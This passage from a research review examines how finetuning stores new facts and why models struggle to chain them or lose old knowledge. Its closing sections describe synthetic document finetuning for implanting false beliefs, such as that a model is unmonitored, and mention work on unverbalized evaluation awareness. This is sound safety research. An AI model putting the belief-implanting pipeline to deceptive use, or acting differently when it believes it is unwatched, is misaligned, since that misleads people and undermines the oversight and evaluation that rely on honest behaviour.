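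Moving a vector from a late layer to an earlier one might help because the model may retrieve the first fact too late to use it. By layer 27, the vector for "embryo" may contain IGFBP3, but the layers that could have looked up a drug for IGFBP3 have already run. Moving the vector back to layer 18 lets those layers process it.

The best patches only partly fit this explanation. All of them wrote into the middle layers, but their source vectors came from either late or early layers. Moving an early vector forward skips several layers, so in those cases the information can't have arrived too late. Dai and colleagues conclude that finetuning stores facts in early or late layers, where the model can use them to answer direct questions, but doesn't reliably make them available in the middle layers that carry out the reasoning.

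They also made these maps during training, in runs that taught a model only the facts behind a single question. Before the model had memorised the facts, no patch helped. Around the time it first recalled them, a region of successful patches appeared away from the diagonal and grew as training went on. The region reached the diagonal in only some runs, and in those the model began to answer the chaining question without help.

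Among the runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch fully restored the answer at the moment of memorisation in 73% of the Llama-3.1-8B runs and 63% of the Qwen2.5-7B runs. Without patching, the models answered correctly at that point in 12% and 5% of those runs, respectively.

### Checking the patches

The patched scores are an upper bound on what moving vectors can achieve, because a question counts as solved if any of the hundreds of layer pairs produces the right answer, and nobody would know the right pair in advance. With so many attempts, some will succeed by luck, so the scores need to be compared with the controls.

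One control varied which token position was patched, using about 500 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had memorised its facts but never learned to chain them. Patching at the starting entity recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% at a random position. Patching at the end-of-text position recovered 40%, which fits the idea that information collects there before the model answers.

Another control inserted the vector of an entity from an unrelated question. Dai and colleagues also asked three Qwen models to reason in two written steps (chain-of-thought prompting). The table shows chaining accuracy on the biomedical facts.

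| Model | No patch | Unrelated vector | Written reasoning | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 15.0% | 13.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 18.4% | 28.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 19.4% | 39.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 20.7% | not reported | 40.4% |

The unrelated vector is a weaker control than it appears in the table. The team wrote it only into the layer it came from, so each question had one attempt per layer, whereas self-patching had one attempt per pair of layers. With the same number of attempts, the unrelated vector would probably do somewhat better.

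Luck can't explain the whole effect, though, because the successful patches fall into the same two groups of layers across the data set. A further test on Qwen2.5-3B supports this. The team took the source vector from the direct question the model had trained on and patched it into the chaining question. Across layer pairs, the success rates correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinary self-patching, so the useful vector already exists when the model answers the direct question.

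### Why training stops too soon

Dai and colleagues attribute the stalled cases to the vanishing loss. Once the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the next-token loss is about 0.01, and the error vectors that drive the weight updates are similarly small. Training on the direct questions then barely changes the model, whether or not the fact has reached the layers that reasoning requires. The loss never rewarded chaining, so any chaining ability is a by-product of learning to recall.

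They turned this diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise self-distillation. It adds a second term to the loss, which for Qwen2.5-3B is

λ · |h₁₈ − h₂₇|² / |h₂₇|²

Here h₁₈ and h₂₇ are the residual stream at the starting entity after layers 18 and 27, averaged over the entity's tokens, and λ sets the term's strength. The gradient treats h₂₇ as fixed, so the term pulls the middle layer towards the later one. In other models, the method uses the layers one half and three quarters of the way up. It needs no chaining questions in training and no patching afterwards.

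| Model | Plain LoRA | With self-distillation (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Chaining accuracy rose by about 95% on the Qwen models and about 20% on the Llama models, while recall stayed at 98% or more. Chaining accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons between runs with the same random seed. It also kept rising after recall had levelled off, as the vanishing-loss explanation predicts. But even the best model failed on four out of five chaining questions.

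The pilot runs complicate the account of why the method works. Pulling layer 18 towards the earlier layer 11 raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 10.2% to 15.9%, so the middle layer doesn't have to receive something that only later layers compute. This agrees with the early group of successful patches. Applying the same term to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, and aligning two late layers had little. Pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 destroyed the model's recall.

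### LoRA and full finetuning

The 1,000-fact experiments used only LoRA, but Dai and colleagues compared LoRA with full finetuning in the runs that taught the facts behind one question at a time. These runs were graded more leniently, with any answer that contained the right one accepted, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

| | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes until the model recalls the facts | 10–11 | 2–3 |
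| Final chaining accuracy, two Qwen models | 32–33% | 59–61% |
| Final chaining accuracy, two Llama models | 30–32% | 30–32% |
| Final intersection accuracy, all four | 85–94% | 89–92% |

Full finetuning memorised the facts several times faster than LoRA. It nearly doubled chaining accuracy on Qwen but did not improve it on Llama. On intersection questions the two methods reached similar final scores, but full finetuning needed 6 to 12 more passes after memorisation to reach stable answers, while LoRA needed at most three.

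Both methods used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, so it's hard to attribute the differences to LoRA itself. Loos and Eberle found an eightfold difference in matching learning rates, so a LoRA run at a higher rate might have closed some of the gap on Qwen. Full finetuning also leaves a large gap between knowing a fact and using it, so the low-rank update isn't the main cause of that gap.

### One new fact and one old one

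Models do much better when only one of the two facts is new. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) finetuned the open model OLMo-7B on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether it would complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". The model already knew that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, so it had to connect a new fact to an old one.

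Nearly all the weights were trained, without LoRA, on 20 invented facts at a time. The score was the rank of the right continuation among all the answers in the set, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 9.5. The model averaged 0.00 on the language questions.

In a second data set, the new fact was the second reasoning step instead of the first. The model learned that the mayor of London is John Doe, and the test asked for the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge. The average rank was 1.8, which is good but no longer perfect.

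Feng and colleagues explain this with what they call extractive structures, which have three parts. Informative components are the layers where finetuning stores the new fact. Upstream components process the question and produce the vector that retrieves the fact. Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the answer, for example by converting Tokyo into Japanese. Pretraining built the upstream and downstream components, so finetuning only has to store the fact in a form they can use.

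To find the informative components, they measured how much the probability of the right answer would rise if only one component received its finetuned weights. The important components were early and middle MLP layers at the name's tokens when the new fact was the first reasoning step, and late MLP layers at the last token when it was the second. These locations match the enrichment and recall pathways that Nief and colleagues found by swapping weights.

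Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing part of the model while it learned the facts. The table shows the average rank of the right answer, so lower is better.

| Layers frozen during finetuning | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |

The model recalled the facts perfectly in all six cases, so direct questions can't reveal where training stored a fact. But the location determines which conclusions the model can draw from it. Freezing the early layers improved performance on the second-step questions, presumably because it forced all the learning into the late layers, where the model needs the facts to answer such questions.

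This suggests that a LoRA adapter on only the first half of the layers might let a model use a new fact as the first step in its reasoning but not as the last. Back and colleagues found such adapters efficient for storing counterfactual statements, but this prediction about reasoning is untested.

The result also suggests why two new facts are so much harder to combine. The model must retrieve the first fact early enough to use it in looking up the second, so each has to be stored in the right part of the model. When Feng and colleagues finetuned all the layers and then reset some of them, they found the facts spread across the model but concentrated in the early and middle layers, which is a poor location for a fact needed in the second step. The comparison with Dai and colleagues is rough, however, because ranking 20 options is much easier than generating the exact name of a drug.

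### How pretraining builds the structures

Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops these structures when it is trained on the consequences of facts it has already learned. If it has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence saying that people in his city speak Japanese, it can lower its loss either by memorising that sentence or by learning to derive it from the earlier fact. If the sentence about language comes first, the model has not yet learned the fact it would need to derive it.

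One experiment tested this with a made-up relation that assigned a random animal to each city, so that the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" has the consequence "John Doe wug the tiger". Models were trained on facts and consequences for 80 names, then on only the facts for 20 new names. Models that had first seen the facts for the 80 names, or had seen the two mixed together, inferred the animals for the new names much better than models that had seen all the consequences first. All three groups had learned the original training sentences equally well.

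A second experiment took the weight change from the stage in which the model learned the consequences and added it to a copy trained on different facts. The copy had learned that the relation "dax" held between a different person and Tokyo. With the added weights, it usually inferred the tiger for that person, and the average rank improved from 9.1 to 1.1. As a control, adding the weight change from a model trained on the consequences alone gave a rank of 8.4. The added weights from the first model therefore contained a general way of getting from cities to animals.

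These effects depend on the training settings. OLMo still learned the facts at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but drew far fewer conclusions from them than at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The team concentrated on settings where the effect was most reliable. The effects were weaker in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B. The model trained on consequences first also showed some ability to infer new ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

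The proposal suggests that the order and content of the documents matter in synthetic document finetuning. If a model already knows an implanted fact, documents that spell out the fact's consequences may teach it more than those specific consequences. None of these studies tested this on documents.

### Choosing which matrices to adapt

Zhao, He and colleagues (*Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, 2026) tried to improve how well a model chains facts by training a LoRA adapter only where the model does its reasoning. For each edited fact, they built a multi-step prompt and estimated how much each connection between the model's attention and MLP modules contributed to the answer. They kept the few thousand most important connections and put rank-32 adapters on the modules those connections link.

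The estimates again show that a chained question uses more of the model than a direct one. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, early MLP layers were important for both kinds of question, but chained questions also involved a cluster of MLP activity around layers 17 to 22. In one worked example, the additional components were mostly in the middle and late layers.

| Model | Training | Direct questions | Two to four steps |
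|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LoRA on the full model | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | LoRA on selected modules | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | LoRA on the full model | 47.6% | 9.8% |
| GPT-J | LoRA on selected modules | 85.2% | 59.3% |

The restricted adapters did much better at reasoning, but they also recalled far more of the edited facts, and a model can't reason from a fact it hasn't learned. On GPT-2 XL, accuracy on the longer questions rose from about half of the accuracy on direct questions to about two thirds, a smaller gain than in the raw scores. The method also chooses modules using the chain of facts behind each question, which plain LoRA doesn't have. An engineer rarely knows in advance which conclusions a model will have to draw from a new fact.

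### Paris, Munich and the crab

A model's existing knowledge also affects how well it can extend a new pattern. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took known relations, such as the one from places to continents, and replaced each answer with a random label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then finetuned a model on sentences about a fictional novel in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab. The sentences never mentioned continents. Finally, they asked for the emblems of places missing from the training data, such as Munich. A model can answer "crab" only by using its knowledge that Paris and Munich are on the same continent.

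They repeated this for 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights, training all the weights each time. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but success on the held-out places and other subjects varied widely by relation.

To explain the variation, they measured each relation's pre-linearity, meaning how well a linear probe can read its answers from the model's vectors before finetuning. The probe reads the vector at the last token of the subject's name, compressed to 16 dimensions. Its score is its accuracy on subjects it didn't train on, minus the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer. Within each model, pre-linearity correlated with success on the new relation at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for four other properties, including how well the model could recall the original relation and how often the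 subjects occur in pretraining text.

Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. A model may therefore answer questions about a relation reliably without being able to use it in reasoning. Mehri and Schütze call such facts "inert" and those the model can reason with "active".

The single-layer formula suggests a plausible reason. Training on "Paris → crab" attaches the label to the vector for Paris, and the update affects Munich in proportion to the overlap between the two cities' vectors. If European places share a direction, training on several of them reinforces "crab" along that direction, while the parts specific to each city largely cancel. If the model represents continents only in some more tangled form, there is no shared direction to attach the label to.

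The models' mistakes support this account. When a model wrongly gave Munich the label "zebra", which stood for Asia, the researchers compared Asia with the probe's guesses. The probe's three top answers accounted for 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects. The original model's top answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

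The strong correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the two measurements are similar. Both train a learner on a few labelled examples and test it on others, using the same subjects and the same model. The correlation may mostly show that finetuning on such labels works much like fitting a linear classifier on the model's existing vectors. This is informative about how old knowledge supports new learning, but the experiment doesn't test whether a fact that finetuning has just added will be active or inert.

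Varied training text may be one way to make new facts active, as the varied biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li suggest.

### When the model can write its reasoning

Most of these tests require the model to answer immediately. If it can write out its reasoning first, it may write "IGFBP3" while working on the embryo question. The name is then in its context, as in the training question about the drug, so the second fact no longer has to be in a later layer than the first.

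This explains the high accuracy with written reasoning in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, written reasoning helped much less, with accuracy reaching 13% on the smallest Qwen model and 39% on the largest. Those figures probably understate the models' ability, because the team had just trained them for 50 passes on bare answers of a few words and the grading marked any answer without the label "Answer:" as wrong. On intersection questions, written reasoning cut accuracy from nearly 80% to between 24 and 40%, which suggests that the prompt or the grading itself lowered the scores. Accuracy also rose steadily with model size, so it is risky to extend the result to current models, which are far larger and usually reason in writing.

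Writing out the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model still has to write down the relevant fact. The chained questions in all of these studies spell out the steps, as in "the drug that targets the genes expressed in embryo". But if someone asks a model trained on the ice cream articles whether Lila Sorvino should worry about a ban on driverless vehicles, nothing in the question prompts the model to recall the carts. It may write a long and sensible answer without mentioning them. Tests that use short facts and explicit chains can't measure how often that happens.

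## Repeated and conflicting updates: what happens to older knowledge

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on only one set of facts. In practice, people finetune the same model several times, and some of the new facts contradict old ones. Suppose a later batch of articles reports that Lila Sorvino has sold the ice cream carts to a rival. Training on these articles might erase the old association between Sorvino and the carts from the weights, or it might leave that association in place and add a stronger one, so that the model names the rival. It might also unintentionally change the model's answers about other businesses.

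### New facts and lost answers

In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported that finetuning a model on facts that are new to it makes it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. Zucchet and colleagues saw similar damage in their small model. Gekhman's group also devised a way to sort facts by how reliably a model recalls them, which involves asking each question many times with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact is highly known if the model always gives the right answer and unknown if it never does.

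Pletenev and colleagues used this sorting to measure the side effects of a LoRA adapter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always answered 2,732 of their 21,036 questions correctly and never answered 14,373 correctly. They trained rank-1 adapters on between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts. The adapters learned nearly all of them, including 98% of the largest set, but the model's other answers got worse. The table covers runs that trained on new facts alone. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many school and university subjects.

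| New facts | Questions the model declined to answer | Highly known facts that became unknown | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,189 | – | 67.7% |
| 1 | 758 | 5 | 68.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 409 | 61.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 392 | 66.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 314 | 66.3% |

Some of the new hallucinations reflect a change in how the model responds. The base model often replied that it couldn't find any information, and training on a single new fact eliminated three quarters of those replies. Every training example contained a confident answer, so the adapter presumably learned to answer any question.

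Training on ten new facts did more harm than training on a hundred. After training on ten, the model gave far fewer distinct answers than before and repeated a few of them very often. It answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times, while the base model's most frequent answer came up 661 times. With only ten answers to learn, the errors may not cancel, which would leave a constant shift towards the same words on almost any question. This is an interpretation, since Pletenev and colleagues examined the answers and not the weights. Their high learning rate of 10⁻³ may also have made the damage worse.

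The team tried to limit the damage by adding 1 or 10 paraphrases of each new question, or 1 or 10 highly known facts for each new one. They recommend adding known facts, which gave the best balance between questions that improved and questions that got worse. But at 3,000 new facts, the least harmful run, which added ten known facts for each new one, learned only 48% of the new facts, so it may have protected old knowledge mainly by learning less. With ten paraphrases of each new fact instead, the model learned 99% of them, but its MMLU score fell to 44.1%.

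### Similar names, shared directions

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied why finetuning makes a model less accurate on facts it already knows. They mostly used full finetuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts in question-and-answer form. On highly known facts left out of training, accuracy first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained on known facts alone, so learning new facts caused the loss.

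LoRA reduced the damage only a little. With adapters on all the matrices, the model ended at 81.4% on the held-out facts at rank 16 and 83.4% at rank 64, compared with 78.0% for full finetuning. The lower rank did not give extra protection. All three models learned about 95% of the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for why finetuning on new facts can lower a model's accuracy on facts it already knew. Finetuning might teach the model to guess, the new facts might use up a limited capacity, or they might interfere with old facts that have similar internal vectors. To test these explanations, they invented places and assigned each a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on known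 facts dropped by 39 points, but with identifiers it never dropped by more than 4 points.

They also made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with random ones. The table shows the result for 10,000 new facts. The team measured similarity in the last layer of the base model, before any finetuning.

| Names of the new places | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
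|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If the model were guessing, or if its memory were full, the results would not depend so strongly on what the places are called. The experiment therefore directly supports the idea that learning a new fact changes old ones to the extent that their inputs overlap, which the toy example of interference only suggested. For example, what the model learns about Bergadena also pushes its answer about Milan towards Greece.

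Kaplan and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. For one old fact, let ρⱼ be the overlap between its subject's vector and that of the j-th new subject, and add up the squares over all M new facts:

S = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_M²

The old fact is more likely to fail as η√(S/d) grows relative to m, where η is the learning rate, d is the length of the vectors and m is the lead that the right answer's score had over the runner-up. On this account, doubling the overlap does as much harm as quadrupling the number of new facts, and facts with a small lead should be the most likely to fail. Consistent with this, accuracy fell by about 21 points on questions that the model had answered correctly only some of the time, compared with 13 on highly known ones.

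But the raw cosines don't fit the formula. A million identifiers with a cosine of 0.45 give a far larger S than 10,000 name-like places with a cosine of 0.71, yet the identifiers did less damage. Part of the 0.45 probably comes from a direction that nearly all inputs share, which would have to be removed before applying the formula. The identifiers also all start with the same few characters, so the model may have learned to treat them as a separate class. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts the order of the conditions.

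*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026) suggests that part of the damage to older knowledge runs along a single shared direction in the weight update. The paper finetuned a pretrained model on new facts and then removed that direction from the update. Before finetuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts. When accuracy on the new facts was 34%, the model recalled 88% of the old facts with the direction removed and 73% with it left in. When accuracy on the new facts was 66%, it recalled 79% and 72%. Removing the direction also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so the direction carried something they had in common.

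Another remedy is to penalise changes in the model's outputs. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. During later training, they penalised differences between the model's next-token probabilities and the copy's. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned 93% of the new ones. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less. Training only the attention layers also preserved old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

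### Twenty facts, one after another

All these runs presented the new facts together. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, instead taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence. For each fact they trained a fresh rank-16 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. They computed the loss only on answer tokens, so this wasn't document finetuning. One fact holds that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Five types of question tested it:

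| Type | What the question asks | Strictly correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How Zorvathine changes phase | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn solid Zorvathine liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How it reacts to cooling, unlike ordinary metals | It melts |

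Strict scoring accepted only the requested conclusion. Lenient scoring also accepted answers that stated the fact without answering the question, so the gap between the two scores measures how often the model recited a fact but failed to use it. When training repeated one statement in two fixed formats, the gap was 26 to 28 points after a single write. With 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Full finetuning gave the same pattern.

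The difference grew over the sequence. After the twentieth write, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts under strict scoring, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained a model on one original fact, followed by ten later ones, and varied the training data for the original and later facts separately. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact afterwards.

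| Training data for the original fact | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the original fact made no clear difference, so thorough training doesn't protect a fact from careless updates later. Varied examples may do less damage because they change the weights less. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 steps on one sentence add up to a larger weight change than 24 steps on different sentences. They didn't control for this.

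### Lost, or only harder to elicit

To check whether the forgotten facts were lost, the team tracked the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact after the last write, but the statement still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact written later.

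Newer facts seem to hide the older one more than erase it. When asked about Zorvathine, the model answers with something it learned more recently, but the older sentence is still much more likely than it was before training. The repeated updates may have attached the newest fact to features that all the questions share, as a constant shift would. That is an interpretation, and the evidence that the older fact survives is indirect. A higher probability for one fixed sentence doesn't show that any prompt would bring out the right answer, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't recover the lost answers.

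Some of the loss is general damage to the model. Over twenty writes with varied examples, average accuracy on 100 unrelated test items fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. But the same models answered 77% of the application and composition questions correctly when the written facts were in the prompt, so most of their ability to reason from these facts had survived.

### Keeping successive adapters apart

If successive adapters write into the same directions, forcing them apart should help. O-LoRA is a method that does this, and O'Neill and colleagues tested it in a separate set-up. Here each fact got a new rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices only, and all earlier adapters stayed frozen but active. (Back and colleagues found that adding up separately trained adapters ruined performance, but here each new adapter trained with the earlier ones already in place.) O-LoRA adds a penalty to the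 loss:

λ Σ |AᵢAₖᵀ|²

The sum runs over all earlier adapters i, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term is zero when every row of the new adapter's A is orthogonal to every row of each earlier A.

The penalty cut the measured overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Strict accuracy on application and composition questions about the first nineteen facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. Merged adapters on all the matrices scored 45.6%. With three runs per condition, these differences are too small to count as an improvement.

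There was little overlap to remove. The inputs to these matrices have 2,560 entries, and two random sets of 16 directions in a space that size overlap by 16/2,560 on average, or about 0.006. The adapters were barely closer than chance. The penalty may also target the wrong quantity. For an input x from an old fact, the newest adapter adds

s BₖAₖx

and this disappears only if the new rows are at right angles to x itself. Being at right angles to the old adapter's rows guarantees that only if x lies entirely within the 16 directions they span. On this reading, the null result doesn't count against the overlap explanation, because Kaplan and colleagues varied the overlap between inputs, which O-LoRA leaves alone.

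### Updates to popular facts

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied which existing facts are most at risk. They built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, linking facts that share an entity. They counted a fact as popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer. In each test, they taught a model one false answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France, using a rank-20 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices. The training set had 150 question-answer pairs for that claim and 500 unrelated pairs.

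They then retested the model on questions up to five links away that it had answered correctly before. The share it now got wrong, called the flip rate, averaged 21% for Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, and 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, with two other Qwen models in between. Popular facts flipped more often than rare ones in all four models. Updates to popular facts also seemed to cause more errors elsewhere, though only Qwen3.5-9B showed this consistently.

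Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that popular facts share retrieval pathways with many others. In all three models they examined, updating a popular fact changed the model's attention to the entity in directly linked questions more than updating a rare one did (0.42 against 0.19 on Qwen3.5-9B). For more distantly linked questions, the pattern was mixed.

Overlapping inputs would lead to a similar prediction if the vectors for well-connected entities resemble those in many other questions, but the study didn't test this. It did rule out similar spelling as the main cause, because fewer than 1% of the pairs had nearly identical names and the correlation between spelling and flips was only 0.05. That doesn't rule out overlapping inputs, since two entities can have similar internal vectors without similar names.

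One of the study's comparisons conflicts with its main finding. To reduce the damage, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's outputs unchanged on 100 questions with popular answers. The table shows average flip rates for Qwen3.5-9B, with ten updates in each row.

| Fact that the update changed | No protection | Protecting popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 80.5% | 71.8% |
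| Average | 77.1% | 66.4% |
| Rare | 85.1% | 67.8% |

Without protection, updates to rare facts did the most damage. The rates are also so high that errors spreading along links can't fully explain them. When the team made 100 updates from a public benchmark at once, Qwen3.5-9B lost 90% of its correct answers even on questions that shared no entity with the updates. That looks like general damage, which would also affect linked facts. The finding that popular answers are fragile is therefore better supported than the claim that errors spread from one fact to the next.

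Protection helped in most comparisons, and protecting popular facts worked best. On that benchmark, the flip rate fell from 90% to 72% with popular facts protected and to 76% with randomly chosen ones protected.

### Training a claim in and out again

When an office changes hands, a good update should teach the model who holds it now without erasing who held it before. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) tested repeated updates to LoRA adapters, including chains of facts such as the succession of chief executives at Amazon. Standard LoRA learned new information well, but in one experiment its forgetting rate, the loss of performance on what the adapter had stored earlier, was 55%. Forgetting also grew with the number of training samples used for updates.

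The opposite worry is that training a model back to the truth could leave the false claim in the weights, where an unusual prompt might still bring it out, if later updates mostly hide earlier ones. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a student project by Le-Cascarino for the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, used synthetic document finetuning to insert false claims, then trained the model to drop them and compared different framings of the corrective texts. It used 34 test questions, enough to detect only large effects.

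Implanting false claims may also disturb knowledge beyond closely related facts. The forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that true and false statements became harder to separate with a linear probe after synthetic document finetuning. This result doesn't establish that the models answered more questions wrongly.

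## Implanted false facts: when a model acts as if a claim were true

Most of the updates described so far taught a model short facts, usually as questions with answers. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead trains a model on documents that describe a world in which a claim is true. Safety researchers use it when a test requires a model to hold a false belief, for example that nobody is monitoring its conversations. A model that only recites the claim when asked is of little use in such a test, so they also check whether it reasons from the claim, defends it when challenged and represents it internally as true.

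### From one claim to thousands of documents

Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published the pipeline in April 2025. Slocum and colleagues use a refined version. Suppose the claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The steps are:

1. Write a universe context, which is a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
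2. Ask a language model what types of document might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. Then ask it for specific ideas within each type, and for a full document on each idea.
3. Have a language model criticise and revise the documents.
4. Put the same short marker at the start of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Train a LoRA adapter to predict the tokens of this mixture, leaving out the loss on the marker.
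6. Ask the finetuned model questions that have one answer if the claim is true and another if it is false.

The universe context specifies details that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still last 365 days if gravity followed an inverse cube law. If these details weren't fixed, the documents would contradict each other.

Researchers vary the training documents by combining many options. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the pipeline starts from 11 key facts and generates 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type. Each of the resulting 33,000 ideas becomes one to ten documents. Sutradhar and Roger combine 18 document types with six writing styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the claim, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. A final editing pass removes hedging and any allusion to the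 truth.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues train on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens. Generating them costs about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A universe context is a few paragraphs long, so nearly all of the 20 million tokens repeat its content in new settings.

Recall can require much less text. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on 1,000 documents totaling two million tokens, and recall of the implanted facts rose from 0% to over 80%. Slocum and colleagues' models typically began to side with the false claim after a similar amount of text, one to five million tokens. Haroen and colleagues also found that SDF often damaged their models' reasoning, so they added a training step to prevent this.

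### Using the claim

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps the claim under scrutiny and challenge (robustness), and whether its internal vectors for the claim resemble those for true statements.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, into Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 70 billion weights. The claims differ in how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

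| Category | Example of an implanted claim |
|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the training data ends | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared SDF, normally with rank-64 LoRA adapters, with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and they kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit, like ROME, rewrites selected weights directly. It can only replace one object in a sentence with another, such as 350°F with 450°F, so they broke each universe context into single-sentence facts.

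To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks where the claim matters but the request doesn't state it, such as writing code for a smart oven, explaining safety rules in commercial bakeries, or making Fermi estimates (rough calculations of an unknown quantity). In one Fermi estimate, the model works out what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the team discarded ambiguous answers.

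Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, except on egregious claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF's success is more surprising than prompting's, since the training documents look nothing like a request to write oven software. The models also gave the false answer just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

Some of the test questions come close to stating the claim, though. In one universe context, human traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, a discovery credited to an invented researcher called Elena Marconi. In the test question, a user asks for help with a trading algorithm and mentions that traders seem to cluster orders around "certain percentage-based retracement levels". The finetuned model cites Marconi's research. A question about the chances of finding exoplanets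 is a better test of a false law of gravity because it hints less at the claim, and the implanted claim affected the answers there too.

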